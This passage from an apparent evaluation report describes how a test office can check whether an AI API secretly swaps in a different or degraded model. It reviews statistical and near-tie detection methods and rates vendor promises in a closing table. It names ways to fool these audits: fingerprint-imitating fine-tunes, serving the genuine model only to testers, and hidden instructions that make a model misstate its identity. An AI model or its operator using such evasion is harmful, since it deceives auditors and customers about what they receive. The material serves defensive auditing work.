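An API can serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines services that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the "fingerprint" of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. A test office should therefore ask which service its contractor buys from. An API's answers can also get worse by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

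Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models often knew their family name but gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time, and that a hidden instruction could make one model claim to be another. Programs that recognise a model's writing style can distinguish different models about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used these programs to tell a model from compressed copies of it, which are cheaper to run, the programs were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

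Statistical tests compare the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each API answer among answers from the auditor's own copy. Both have trouble detecting when a host substitutes another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from a compressed copy, the equality test flagged the substitution no more often than it would by chance.

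*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by looking for individual answers that don't fit. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own machine and scores how unlikely each API answer is under that model. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. In a batch of 200, it allows between five and eight of these, depending on the model and settings, before it raises an alarm.

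Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. With long answers, it caught that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers. The requests cost less than 16 cents per audit.

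All of these checks require the weights of the model the vendor claims to be serving, so the army can use them on a company that hosts an open-weight model, but not on Anthropic or OpenAI when they serve their own closed models.

Chauvin and colleagues offer a method that needs no weights, though it checks something narrower, whether the model has changed. They look for short inputs for which two possible next tokens are nearly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a tie it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The auditor finds such inputs by sending random tokens three times each, then picks five and records 50 answers to each. A later check needs only three new answers per input.

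In laboratory tests on nine small models, the method distinguished changed from unchanged models well, even when the change was a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Up to 78% of 131 commercial services had usable inputs. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched the host's public notice that it had redirected a Mistral model's traffic to a different model. The researchers included only cheap services, so the results may not carry over to the strongest closed models.

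An army could record a baseline on the first morning of its test and repeat the check every day. The inputs are meaningless tokens, so they disclose nothing about the army's plans. If the answers change halfway through the test, the army can stop before it sends the remaining items. The check can't show that the baseline came from the promised model, and a change of hardware or software could also alter the answers.

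A determined vendor could defeat some of these methods. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a provider could undermine equality tests by fine-tuning a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. Neither these checks nor attestation in an enclave would catch a vendor that served the right model only to the test office. To detect that, the army needs the comparison with an ordinary account.

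### Which promises the army can check

The ratings below assume a closed model behind a commercial API unless otherwise noted. "Checkable" means the army would probably catch a substantial breach. "Partly checkable" means it could catch some breaches but would miss many.

| Promise | What could show a breach | What could support compliance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts not stored | A copy found in an inspection or a lawsuit | A watched search that finds the control phrase but not the army's, plus the history of the settings | Partly checkable, with access to the vendor's systems |
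| Prompts not read by staff | An entry in an access log, or unexplained use of the army's key | Logs that correctly recorded a trial access; they may miss other routes | Rests on trust |
| No training on the prompts | Two or more canary codes, or a large gap between exposed and fresh items | No codes and a small gap, which make only a large or often-repeated leak unlikely | Partly checkable |
| No tuning against the test | High scores on the familiar format and low ones on the same skill in a new form; internal documents or a witness | Very little that an outsider can see | Rests on trust |
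| Same model throughout the test | A lasting change in the answers to near-tied inputs | Stable answers from the first day to the last | Checkable where the API has usable inputs |
| Promised model, open weights | Too many answers that the claimed model finds surprising | Few such answers in several hundred requests | Checkable, except for very similar models |
| Promised model, closed weights | Answers that differ between the test account and an ordinary one | Matching answers, which show only that both accounts get the same model | Rests mostly on trust |
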